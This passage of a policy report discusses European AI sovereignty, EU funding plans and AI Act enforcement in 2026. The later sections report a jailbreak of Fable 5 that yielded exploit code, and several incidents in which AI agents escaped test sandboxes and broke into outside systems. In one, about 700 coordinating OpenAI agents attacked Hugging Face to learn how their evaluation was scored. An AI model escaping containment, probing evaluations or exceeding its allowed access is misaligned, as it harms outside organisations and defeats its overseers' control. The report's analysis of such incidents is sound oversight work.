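The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, Americans included. The two models were three days old. Anthropic's older models kept working, and a European company still using those would have noticed no change.

The order was issued because Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), not because of Europe. They got the model to point out weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It repeated the test on weaker models, which all found the same weaknesses and could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so Europeans could still get from China the ability that the order kept from them.

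Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The cut-off had lasted 18 days, a little longer than the two weeks newspapers usually report. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. DW reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the controls were lifted because the company had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

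On 26 June, four days before the general release, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Partners abroad had to wait while Anthropic negotiated for them. Mythos 5 was the version with no equal substitute, since Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. For some days, European defenders therefore lacked the best tool for protecting their networks, which American defenders already had.

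Politicians quickly called the American power a "kill switch". Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the US was "more than willing to use it". Aura Salla, a Finnish member, said Europe could not go on relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". Rubio responded in a cable to diplomats on 16 July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rubio tells diplomats to push back on tech 'kill switch' talk*, which draws on a Reuters report. He wrote that "there is no government 'magic button'" and that neither pausing narrow uses nor asking for a 30-day test before release amounted to a kill switch. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order.

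Rubio was right that no official in Washington can press a button that turns off a model, but a letter to the company was enough. "Narrow uses" is a poor description of the June order, which covered everything any foreigner might do with two models.

### SpaceX and Ukraine in October

Four months later, another American supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceX, slowed Ukrainian drones that relied on its Starlink satellite service. President Zelenskyy said the disruption left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Carolan reports that Ukraine and its allies began looking for a replacement, but that the planned European alternative is not due until 2029.

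The Starlink episode in Ukraine involved satellite internet rather than AI, and a country outside the EU. It is still relevant to a part of the definition that the June episode did not test, because a company changed the terms of a service that remained available. Anthropic's customers regained access to their model in less than three weeks, but a country that wants to do without Starlink may have to wait three years for a substitute.

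### Would Mistral or a Chinese model be enough?

Mistral is Europe's best candidate for a sovereign supplier. It is also a good illustration of how the three aims come apart.

Mistral does well on legal control. It is based in Paris, answers to French and EU law, and publishes the weights of many of its models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. A customer who has downloaded a Mistral model can keep using it even if the company goes bankrupt.

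Ownership is more mixed. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, ASML provided most of it and became the largest shareholder, but American venture capital firms and Nvidia also took part. These minority investors can't switch off Mistral's systems. Its reliance on American chips matters more, since it planned its own data centre south of Paris around some 18,000 Nvidia processors. An American export ban would not stop chips already running, but Mistral could not buy the next generation, and its models would slowly fall further behind.

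Mistral's models lag behind American and Chinese ones but are a good enough substitute for summarising documents or answering customers' letters. The lag makes them inadequate for finding security flaws before an attacker does, since the attacker may be using a better model.

The Chinese companies behind Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi also publish their weights. Reiners considers these models comparable in performance to American ones and much cheaper to run, and thinks Europeans may find them irresistible. A Chinese model running on a European machine meets the substitutes test better than Mistral's models do, and neither Beijing nor Washington can withdraw the copy, but it fails the ownership test completely.

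Legal control is harder to judge. The data can stay on site, and European law applies to whoever runs the model. But inspecting a model's weights cannot yet rule out that its developer trained in hidden behaviour, and Chinese models tend to follow the Chinese government's position on sensitive political questions. The developers can also stop publishing new versions whenever they or their government choose. Reiners considers the timing bad because fear of the Americans is making Chinese models attractive just as Europe has come to share American worries about Chinese technology.

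Much of the protection in both cases comes from having a downloaded copy of the model. An American model with published weights would be equally hard to switch off. A European company that kept its best model on its own servers could cut off its customers just as Anthropic did, although a European court could hear their complaint.

| | European ownership | Works as a substitute | European legal control |
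|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers | No | Only against the failure of another company, not against a US order | Weak: a US order stopped it in hours |
| Mistral model on European machines | Mostly, but with American chips | For everyday tasks | Strong |
| Chinese open-weight model on European machines | No, and with American chips | For most tasks | Strong over data and access, weak over what is inside the model |

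### The case for sovereignty

The argument for spending a lot of money on AI sovereignty has four steps: others can exploit Europe's dependence, they will do so, capacity at home would remove the risk, and removing it is worth the cost. Someone can accept the early steps and still reject the conclusion.

Few people dispute that others can exploit Europe's dependence, and the June order made that harder to deny. Still, Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger, because a government that wants to bully its allies has better ways than telling its most profitable companies to stop selling. Europe could also retaliate, through ASML or by closing its large market. But the government issued the June order even though it hurt an American company and its American customers. A supplier's government can also gain from the dependence without cutting anyone off, if the risk of it makes Europeans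 more careful about fining an American company.

Whether anyone *will* exploit it is more doubtful. On one view, Europe has mistaken a clumsy American decision for a threat. Washington was reacting hurriedly to a security report in June and used what Reiners calls the only tool available to it. American officials also know that customers who feel unsafe will look elsewhere. They loosened controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because they feared handing the market to the Chinese company Huawei.

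The American refusal to give guarantees is the best evidence on the other side. If the US has no intention of withholding AI from its allies, it would give up little by promising not to. Viola still came home without a guarantee. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June, but by October, Reiners reports, US controls on the most advanced models had only tightened. He believes Washington could calm Europe by guaranteeing access. He is probably right in the short run, but one administration's guarantee may not bind the next. None of this shows that a deliberate cut-off is likely. A fair version of the argument requires only that the risk be large enough to be worth insuring against, as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

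The third step, from home capacity to safety, is the weakest. A European model trained on Nvidia chips in a European data centre still depends on a foreign supplier. Replacing those chips too would take Europe many years, if it could do it at all, and a weaker home-made model might leave it more exposed to hackers in the meantime. Home capacity can't remove the risk of being cut off, but it can delay the harm, which is mostly why Mistral is useful to Europe. Users lose a foreign model the same day its company stops serving it, whereas chips already in Europe would keep working for years after a foreign government stopped further sales, leaving time to negotiate or find another seller.

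Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, makes the sharpest attack on the cost of AI sovereignty. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments that each pay for a national cloud and a national model, in markets too small to support even one, and end up with "synchronized mediocrity". He argues that by the time they have copied last year's breakthrough, the Americans will have made the next one. He says the US, which had no large manufacturer of 5G mobile network equipment, did better by buying it from trusted allies and building the profitable services on top.

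This argument is strong against 27 national models but weaker against one European effort for a market of about 450 million people. Helberg was also writing mainly about a United Nations plan for every country to have its own basic AI capacity. His 5G example partly supports the case for European sovereignty. Two of the main trusted suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, were European, and the US was so unwilling to depend on a supplier it did not trust that it paid small telephone companies to remove their Huawei equipment. Europeans who worry about American AI are applying the same reasoning to the US. As Reiners notes, Helberg does not address why Europe wants sovereignty.

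Kilcoyne, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank, makes a better objection in *The sane insanity of digital sovereignty*, because he grants that the fears are reasonable. The US restricts chip exports, China builds its own chips, India makes companies store data locally, and some Europeans want €300 billion for a complete set of European technology. He argues that each of these is sensible by itself, but together they could destroy the integrated digital economy that made everyone richer. However, Europe can't keep that economy open alone. If the US and China are protecting themselves regardless, European restraint saves money but doesn't bring the old system back.

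How convincing the last step is depends on the cost. In the spring, according to Agence Europe, the Commission estimated that autonomy in cloud services, AI and chips would cost €320 billion over ten years. Von der Leyen gave a higher estimate in Dublin for her wider ambitions. At such prices it makes little sense to insure everything. Defence, hospitals, power grids and the software that protects them are much more worth insuring than office assistants.

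### European preference or more suppliers

The governments that accept most of this argument disagree about how to act on it. One side wants European preference, meaning rules that make public bodies, and sometimes companies that receive subsidies, favour European products. Macron's call for customers at home fits this position. Cloud companies get cheaper and better as they grow, so European ones may never catch up unless someone buys from them while they are still behind.

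The other side would rather have more suppliers, European or not. Member states took this position in draft conclusions on the EU's 2030 digital targets, which asked the Commission to consider an "open approach" to technological sovereignty, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants to see a pragmatic but targeted revision*. Italy has gone further and signed a joint statement on AI with the United States at a Pax Silica summit. Decode39, an Italian news outlet, describes the US idea behind the summit as "trusted interdependence", in contrast to national self-sufficiency. The EU and Canada have also been looking for ways to bargain together and explore alternatives to American AI.

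Von der Leyen promised a "Made in Europe" label and in March 2026 presented the Industrial Accelerator Act, a law to favour European industry. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy* describes how months of negotiation with the member states reduced a general preference to minimum quotas for certain sectors. The foundation, which is close to the German Greens, regrets this. Governments of countries that export a lot fear retaliation, and finance ministers may not want to pay more for worse cloud services.

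Having more suppliers is the better approach where several countries have good ones, as they do for data centres and many applications, and could for cloud services. It works badly for advanced models and chips, where Europe is most exposed, because there are few alternative suppliers. The best models come from the US and China, and the best AI chips come from one American designer and one Taiwanese manufacturer. European preference doesn't solve that problem either, at least not soon, because government orders can keep Mistral in business but can't give it a model as good as Mythos 5.

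Publishing source code is one way to avoid part of the dispute, although it would not increase Europe's supply of chips. The Commission's June package includes an Open Source Strategy, which DeHavilland regards as a less protectionist route to sovereignty. Public bodies can inspect and reuse open-source software, and can change supplier without starting again.

DeHavilland suggests judging the cloud law by whether public bodies change what they buy. They could instead classify most of their work as not very sensitive and stay with the American companies, which would still qualify for it. The Irish Times' *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (2026), published two days before the leaders met, judged that Brussels was moving in the right direction but could push national governments further. Those governments sign many of the contracts and can choose a different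 supplier without an EU law.

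## Paying for European AI: gigafactories and the next EU budget

Every kind of AI sovereignty costs money, and the leaders in Dublin did not settle who would pay. The EU's annual budget is only about 1% of its economic output, and the largest shares go to farmers and poorer regions. The EU's AI plans therefore depend on national governments and, above all, private investors.

### Money mobilised and money spent

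Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the EU's main programme for AI investment, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Stanciuc, it promised to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models. A group of companies and investors pledged about €150 billion of the total, and the Commission said it would add the other €50 billion.

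A total of money "mobilised" includes all the private investment that public money is supposed to attract, so it can be much larger than the amount the EU spends. If the EU gives €1 billion towards a data centre and companies put in €2 billion, officials can report €3 billion mobilised. The gap can be even wider with a guarantee, where the EU promises to cover part of an investor's losses. It may never pay anything, yet the whole investment counts.

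That is a fair way to count if the investors would otherwise have stayed away, which is hard to know. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors found that the reported totals for the EU's previous big investment plan overstated some of the investment, and that some projects could have found the money elsewhere.

Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU meets its technology targets when it buys the asset or guarantees the market, and misses them when it relies on private money. This is plausible, if only because a public body can keep a promise to buy something without anyone else's help. Public bodies bought the supercomputers for the EU's existing network of 19 smaller AI data centres. The gigafactories are a harder test because two thirds of the money is supposed to be private.

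### From four gigafactories to seven

The plan began in February 2025 with four sites, and by April the Commission was talking of up to five. By June, companies had sent in 76 outline proposals from 16 countries. The Commission meant to invite formal bids at the end of 2025 but did so only on 30 July 2026, by which time the number of sites had grown to seven.

*EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes €10 billion of public money will draw in another €20 billion from private investors for the seven sites. Each site is to have at least 100,000 cutting-edge AI chips, giving it about four times the power of a data centre in the existing network. Together, the seven would more than double the network's computing power. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train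 AI technologies* (2026).

The EU and national governments share the public funding. Under the programme's rules, the EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. Two shares of 17% add up to about a third, the same proportion as €10 billion out of €30 billion, so the EU and the national governments would probably pay around €5 billion each.

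The €30 billion that von der Leyen cited in Dublin is the total from the July call. It is 50% more than the 2025 total of €20 billion, most likely because there are more sites. The cost per gigafactory is similar, at €4 billion to €5 billion each for the four or five in the 2025 plan and about €4.3 billion each for the seven now planned. Both totals combine public and private money. Private investors alone are now expected to provide €20 billion, which matches the 2025 total by coincidence.

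Even €4.3 billion per site looks tight. It comes to about €43,000 per chip, and Nvidia's best chips have sold for $30,000 or more each. The rest would have to cover the building, cooling, networking and power supply. Much of the money would also leave Europe at once, since the chips are American.

The delay had two main causes. The Commission first needed a change to the law on the EU's joint supercomputing programme, which governments approved only in January 2026. The larger problem is money. Stanciuc reports that the gigafactories are caught up in the dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the next long-term budget. According to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026), firm commitments came to only about €1 billion when the call opened.

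The timing makes this worse. The next budget starts in January 2028, only months before the sites are due to open, so companies would have to order chips and start building before most of the EU's share was available. Banks will want to know what the subsidy is before they lend to such a project, and nobody can tell them yet.

### How large the plan is

The gigafactory plan totals €30 billion, or about $33 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's October 2026 article "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...". The plan equals about 4.5% of that, or roughly 16 days of the four companies' spending.

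The comparison is unfair to Europe in some ways. The companies' figure covers the whole world, including their data centres in Europe, and part of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The European figure leaves out private projects like the ones SoftBank is planning in France. Europe also doesn't need as much computing power as four companies that sell it worldwide.

In other ways, the comparison overstates Europe's relative spending. The companies' figure is for a single year, while the gigafactories would take several years to build. If the €30 billion were spread over two years, each year's share would be little more than 2% of what the companies spend annually. The companies also already have the money, whereas most of the European sum has yet to be secured.

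Seven gigafactories could still be very useful to European researchers and to companies that want to train specialised models or run existing ones under European law. But they are too few to let Europe compete with the American companies at the frontier, and it would be a mistake to justify them to voters on that basis.

### The European Competitiveness Fund

Costa hopes larger sums will come from the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission proposed in July 2025 as part of its draft budget for 2028 to 2034. The fund would merge more than a dozen existing programmes for industry and technology, so that a company could apply in one place and the Commission could move money as technology changed. Together with the research programme Horizon Europe, it would be worth about €409 billion over seven years, including roughly €50 billion for digital technology such as AI.

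The fund can't spend anything until all 27 governments agree on a budget and the European Parliament consents. If there is no deal by the end of 2027, the old spending ceilings carry over under the treaty. That would keep the EU running but would not give a new fund an agreed amount of money.

### The fight over the budget

The Commission's draft budget is worth nearly €2 trillion with expected inflation included, and about €1.76 trillion without it. Totals in the press vary partly because some include inflation and others do not.

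Most governments belong to one of two camps on the budget. According to the think tank Bruegel, as cited in Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026), six fiscally conservative countries led by Germany want a smaller budget, while 17 "Friends of Cohesion", including Italy and Spain, want to protect farm subsidies and regional funds. The six used to be known as the "frugals" and now call themselves "modernisers".

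The frugals say that defence and aid to Ukraine already strain their national finances. Germany told other ministers in May that the Commission's proposed increase was not financially viable, according to eucrim's *Deliberations on the New EU Long-Term Budget*. Euronews (2026) reports that the Friends of Cohesion signed a document that month asking for more money for agriculture.

Neither camp opposes spending on AI. But each country is guaranteed a share of regional funds, while companies have to compete for money from the Competitiveness Fund, which is likely to favour countries with many strong technology companies. If money moved from regional funds to the Competitiveness Fund, a poorer country would lose a guaranteed payment in return for the chance that one of its companies beats a German or French rival, so it is rational for its government to refuse. Germany's companies might win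 a lot of the money, but its government is mainly concerned about the total bill. Competitiveness spending is therefore both camps' second priority, which makes it easy to cut.

The drafts have moved in that direction. Cyprus, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU before Ireland, proposed a 2% cut in June. Liboreiro (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Brussels to discuss Ukraine, China shock* that this was more than enough for the countries defending farm and regional funding, but far too little for the frugal countries. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the next draft would have to be "significantly less costly", according to Agence Europe.

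Ireland produced that draft on 10 October. It cut the Commission's figure by €141 billion, or 8%, while protecting farm and regional funds, according to The Brussels Times' *Ireland proposes €140 billion EU budget cut* (2026). Sparing these funds, the largest items in the budget, meant deeper cuts elsewhere. Carla Tavares, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, put the cut to competitiveness at 12.8% in The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026). Ireland had made competitiveness a theme of its presidency, and a month after the draft it hosted the leaders' discussion of how to pay for AI. But the presidency had to find a text that 27 governments could accept, so the draft may not reflect what Ireland itself wanted.

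Few people liked the proposal. Bruegel called it the "worst possible compromise" because it could leave competitiveness and defence badly short of money. Von der Leyen said it "puts us in a straitjacket", halving the budget's flexibility and fixing 99.5% of the spending in advance. Her objection is especially serious for AI because the budget governments negotiate in 2026 has to last until 2034, and nobody knows which AI investments will make sense by then.

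The two sides do not even agree on whether the Commission's draft is large. The frugals say it would raise the budget by up to 60%, while Siegfried Mureșan, another of Parliament's negotiators, says it only keeps the budget at its present level. Both claims are defensible because they use different measures. The frugals compare amounts in euros, which include inflation and repayment of pandemic debt. Parliament leaves out the repayments and measures the rest as a share of the economy, which has also grown.

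The leaders met again in Brussels on 26 and 27 November. The agenda covered the budget, financing for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank, with no separate item on AI (European Council, 2026). The headline of The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026) suggests that the leaders were still far apart. According to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026), there is serious doubt over whether they can agree on the budget by the end of the year. Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026) reports that they will resume the talks on 17 and 18 December. If they fail again, the talks will run into 2027, when France, Italy and Poland hold elections, and few leaders want to defend a larger payment to Brussels during a campaign.

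### The €500 billion estimate and the equity fund

Von der Leyen's estimate in Dublin of at least €500 billion was far larger than any of these plans, and accounts differ on what it covers. Xinhua reported it as the cost of Europe's broader technological sovereignty. Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that it would pay for computing power and Europe's own top AI models, among other things, with money from private investors and the next EU budget. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) applies the figure to computing capacity alone.

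The broad reading is more likely. At €4.3 billion each, €500 billion would buy more than 110 gigafactories, which nobody has proposed. The Commission's spring estimate for cloud services, AI and chips together was also much lower, at €320 billion over ten years, though the two figures are hard to compare without knowing how many years the €500 billion covers. EconoTimes is right, however, that the €500 billion is a statement of need and not a target the EU has adopted.

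The digital part of the Competitiveness Fund would cover about a tenth of it, even if governments made no cuts to the fund. Fabian Zuleeg, chief economist of the European Policy Centre, another think tank, argues that national budgets can't meet Europe's investment needs alone and that the EU should consider borrowing jointly again, as it did during the pandemic. But governments have not yet agreed on how to repay that debt, so they are unlikely to borrow jointly for AI soon.

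Von der Leyen had promised the leaders a financing proposal for their next meeting. On 25 November, the day before that meeting, the Commission proposed a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to buy stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. Virkkunen said that no company should have to leave Europe for lack of finance. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* that the fund's legal basis is in the Quantum Act, a law proposed the same day.

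The fund is meant for companies that have outgrown existing EU support. The European Innovation Council invests up to €30 million in a company, and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). A company like Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in a single round, needs more than that. Unlike a subsidy, buying shares gives the public part of the profits if the company succeeds and may give it some say if a foreign buyer appears. But the public loses its money if the company fails, and 27 governments will be tempted to favour their own companies.

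The fund depends on the same EU budget as the other plans. Virkkunen called €50 billion a "starting point", and the EU, national governments and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, are again supposed to use it to attract private capital. The table shows the status of each sum. The sums overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Sum | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
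|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | InvestAI | A target from 2025, mostly private pledges |
| €30 billion | Seven gigafactories | Open to bids since July, with about €1 billion firmly committed at that point |
| About €50 billion | Digital part of the Competitiveness Fund | A proposal that needs the next budget |
| €50 billion | Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | A proposal whose size depends on the next budget |
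| €500 billion or more | Technological sovereignty | The Commission's estimate of what Europe needs |

### Whether computing power is the best thing to buy

Politicians like gigafactories because they can announce, count and open them. Europe needs some computing power of its own, especially for public services that should not depend on a foreign supplier. But the money could also go to other things, some of which may do more for Europe.

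Energy is the cost most closely tied to the data centres. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the US and China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. A gigafactory that used 150 megawatts around the clock and paid €60 more per megawatt-hour than an American competitor would spend about €80 million more a year. Over five years that would be €400 million, nearly a tenth of what the site cost to build. This is a significant handicap, but the price of chips matters much more. The better argument for cheaper energy is that it would also help steelworks, chemical plants and households, although it would cost governments far more than a few data centres.

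The case for funding adoption is stronger. Only about a fifth of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to the EU's statistical office, and a company that doesn't use AI gains nothing from a nearby data centre. Von der Leyen herself said in her annual address to Parliament in September that Europe could gain more from AI than anyone else without developing the most advanced technology itself, according to *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with asking two months later for money to build top European models. For now, though, faster adoption would mostly mean buying more American AI, which would deepen Europe's dependence. It is also unclear how much public money would help, since many companies lack trained staff or a clear use for AI more than they lack funds.

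Capital markets may be the cheapest of these problems to fix. Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, Stanciuc reports, even though Europeans save a great deal. Since 2015 the EU has been trying to integrate its national markets so that a pension fund in one country can easily invest in a start-up in another. Integration needs hardly any public money, but governments would have to give up some control over financial supervision and adapt their insolvency laws, which they have resisted. The equity fund is partly meant to make up for that failure with public money.

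Research takes the longest to produce results, and the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, is part of the same contested budget. A university group that can't get time on a large computer will work on smaller problems or move to an American company, so cutting research to pay for gigafactories, or the reverse, would weaken both.

Seven gigafactories therefore look like too many to start with. Chips become outdated quickly, and a site that opens half empty in 2028 will have lost much of its value by the time customers arrive. The governments could begin with two or three sites where hospitals, ministries, universities and companies have already signed up to use the machines, and decide on the others once they know what the next budget contains.

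## Safety, trust and the EU's own rules

The second half of the Dublin agenda covered risks and safety. The EU already has the AI Act for this, so the leaders did not have to begin by finding money. Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the most advanced models, though this helps more with some risks than with others.

### Four different worries

The leaders' discussion ranged from cybersecurity to children's rights. Their concerns fall into four groups, and a measure that helps with one may not help with the others.

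AI systems can act against their makers' intentions. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model found information online and guessed login details that it mistook for part of the exercise. That looks more like a misunderstanding than a rebellion, but the companies' systems were breached either way. Hinton warns mostly about much worse versions of this problem.

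People can also misuse AI on purpose, and governments worry most about hacking. In April Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better at finding them.

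The same skill helps defenders, so the EU wants access to these models as well as control over them. The European Commission (2026) published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity on 7 July. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that models with strong hacking abilities "must be safe" and that "Europeans must have access to use them". Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU wants to expand its own capacity to evaluate such models, but only by 2027.

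The third group of concerns covers harm to rights, children and democracy. In January the Commission opened an investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, after users got its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. It used the EU's law on online platforms because the AI Act did not yet ban such tools. To protect democracy, the Act relies largely on telling people when they are dealing with AI. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, doubts that this is enough, because chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to one. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes her as saying that a label does not show whether the content is accurate.

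Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank reported early in 2026 that AI had raised labour productivity by about 4% at the European companies that adopted it, with no sign of job losses so far. Their data predate companies' use of agents that can do a day's work unaided, so the finding may not last. On market power, the Commission told Meta in February of its preliminary view that the company had broken competition rules by shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

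Costa seems to take the economic group seriously. In early December he said that AI "will redefine Europe's social model", according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026). But the AI Act does little about that change. It will impose duties on employers who use AI to sort job applications, but replacing a whole department with AI will mostly be a matter for national labour law.

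### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for, from uses it bans to uses it leaves unregulated. A model with many possible uses does not fit this scheme, so lawmakers added a separate chapter for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the duties in this chapter depend on a model's capabilities.

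Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach or from harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", according to the copy of the Act on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others.

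Providers of these models have four more duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against attackers.

The last duty is mostly about stopping outsiders from stealing the model. The risk that a model will escape falls under risk assessment.

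The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control and hacking among the risks that providers must examine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

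### What the Commission can do since August

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model or have independent experts do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. A procedural law that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission gets technical access to a model and how a company can defend itself before any fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

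A fine can reach €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore have to pay up to €1.5 billion. That would be a substantial loss, although such a company might spend as much on a few weeks of computing.

Restricting a model is the stronger threat, but it would be awkward to carry out. European companies that use the model would lose it, much as they lost Fable 5 in June, and this time the order would come from Brussels. A restriction would also do little about accidents during testing, since a company barred from selling a model in Europe could still test it in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could shut down the offending model and say it now uses a different one. He wants regulators to specify measures that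 prevent the next incident, such as limits on a model's internet access until its maker has solved the problem.

The AI Office is small for this work. In July a Commission official said it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but funding for them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, because an office of this size cannot watch dozens of companies closely, and there is little risk that a typical provider of a small translation model will lose control of it.

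Enforcing the AI Act could also provoke the United States. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, on competition in digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most developers of the best models are American, so almost any serious use of the AI Act risks the same response. European governments would face this at a time when they also want guaranteed access to those companies' models.

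### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first real test of the law began in July, at most three weeks before the Commission got its powers. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its models when its agents, which were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored. Early reports had described a single agent running on two OpenAI models.

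Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was a failure of control, but the damage was the kind governments expect from criminals. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous when it escapes, so it makes little sense to leave hacking to the cybersecurity agencies and loss of control to the AI researchers.

Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and got into the systems of three outside organisations. An earlier OpenAI case reflects worse on the EU's rules. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act requires. These incidents make the Estonian and Finnish request for EU-level arrangements for serious incidents look sensible, but such arrangements will work only if companies report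 their incidents.

The Commission began with formal requests for information, which it had sent to more than 30 providers by late September. The requests covered security, outside testing and how providers monitor their models after release. On 9 October it called a special meeting of its panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself.

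Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. At the Irish AI conference in Dublin that same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had "started enforcing these rules" but did not name the two companies.

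The Commission had still not opened a formal investigation when the leaders met in November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to open one into each company, possibly that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. Opening an investigation would start a procedure in which the company can see the file and answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It would not mean that either company had broken the law.

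Five months from a break-in to a possible investigation is quick for the Commission, whose competition cases often take years, but slow compared with the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models since July. A decision in 2028 about the agents of 2026 would have little practical use unless it made clear what the companies must do before their next test.

### Does the law cover a model in testing?

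The companies' best defence is an exemption for research. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption makes sense because a university group should be able to try out an idea without first filling in the forms for a finished product.

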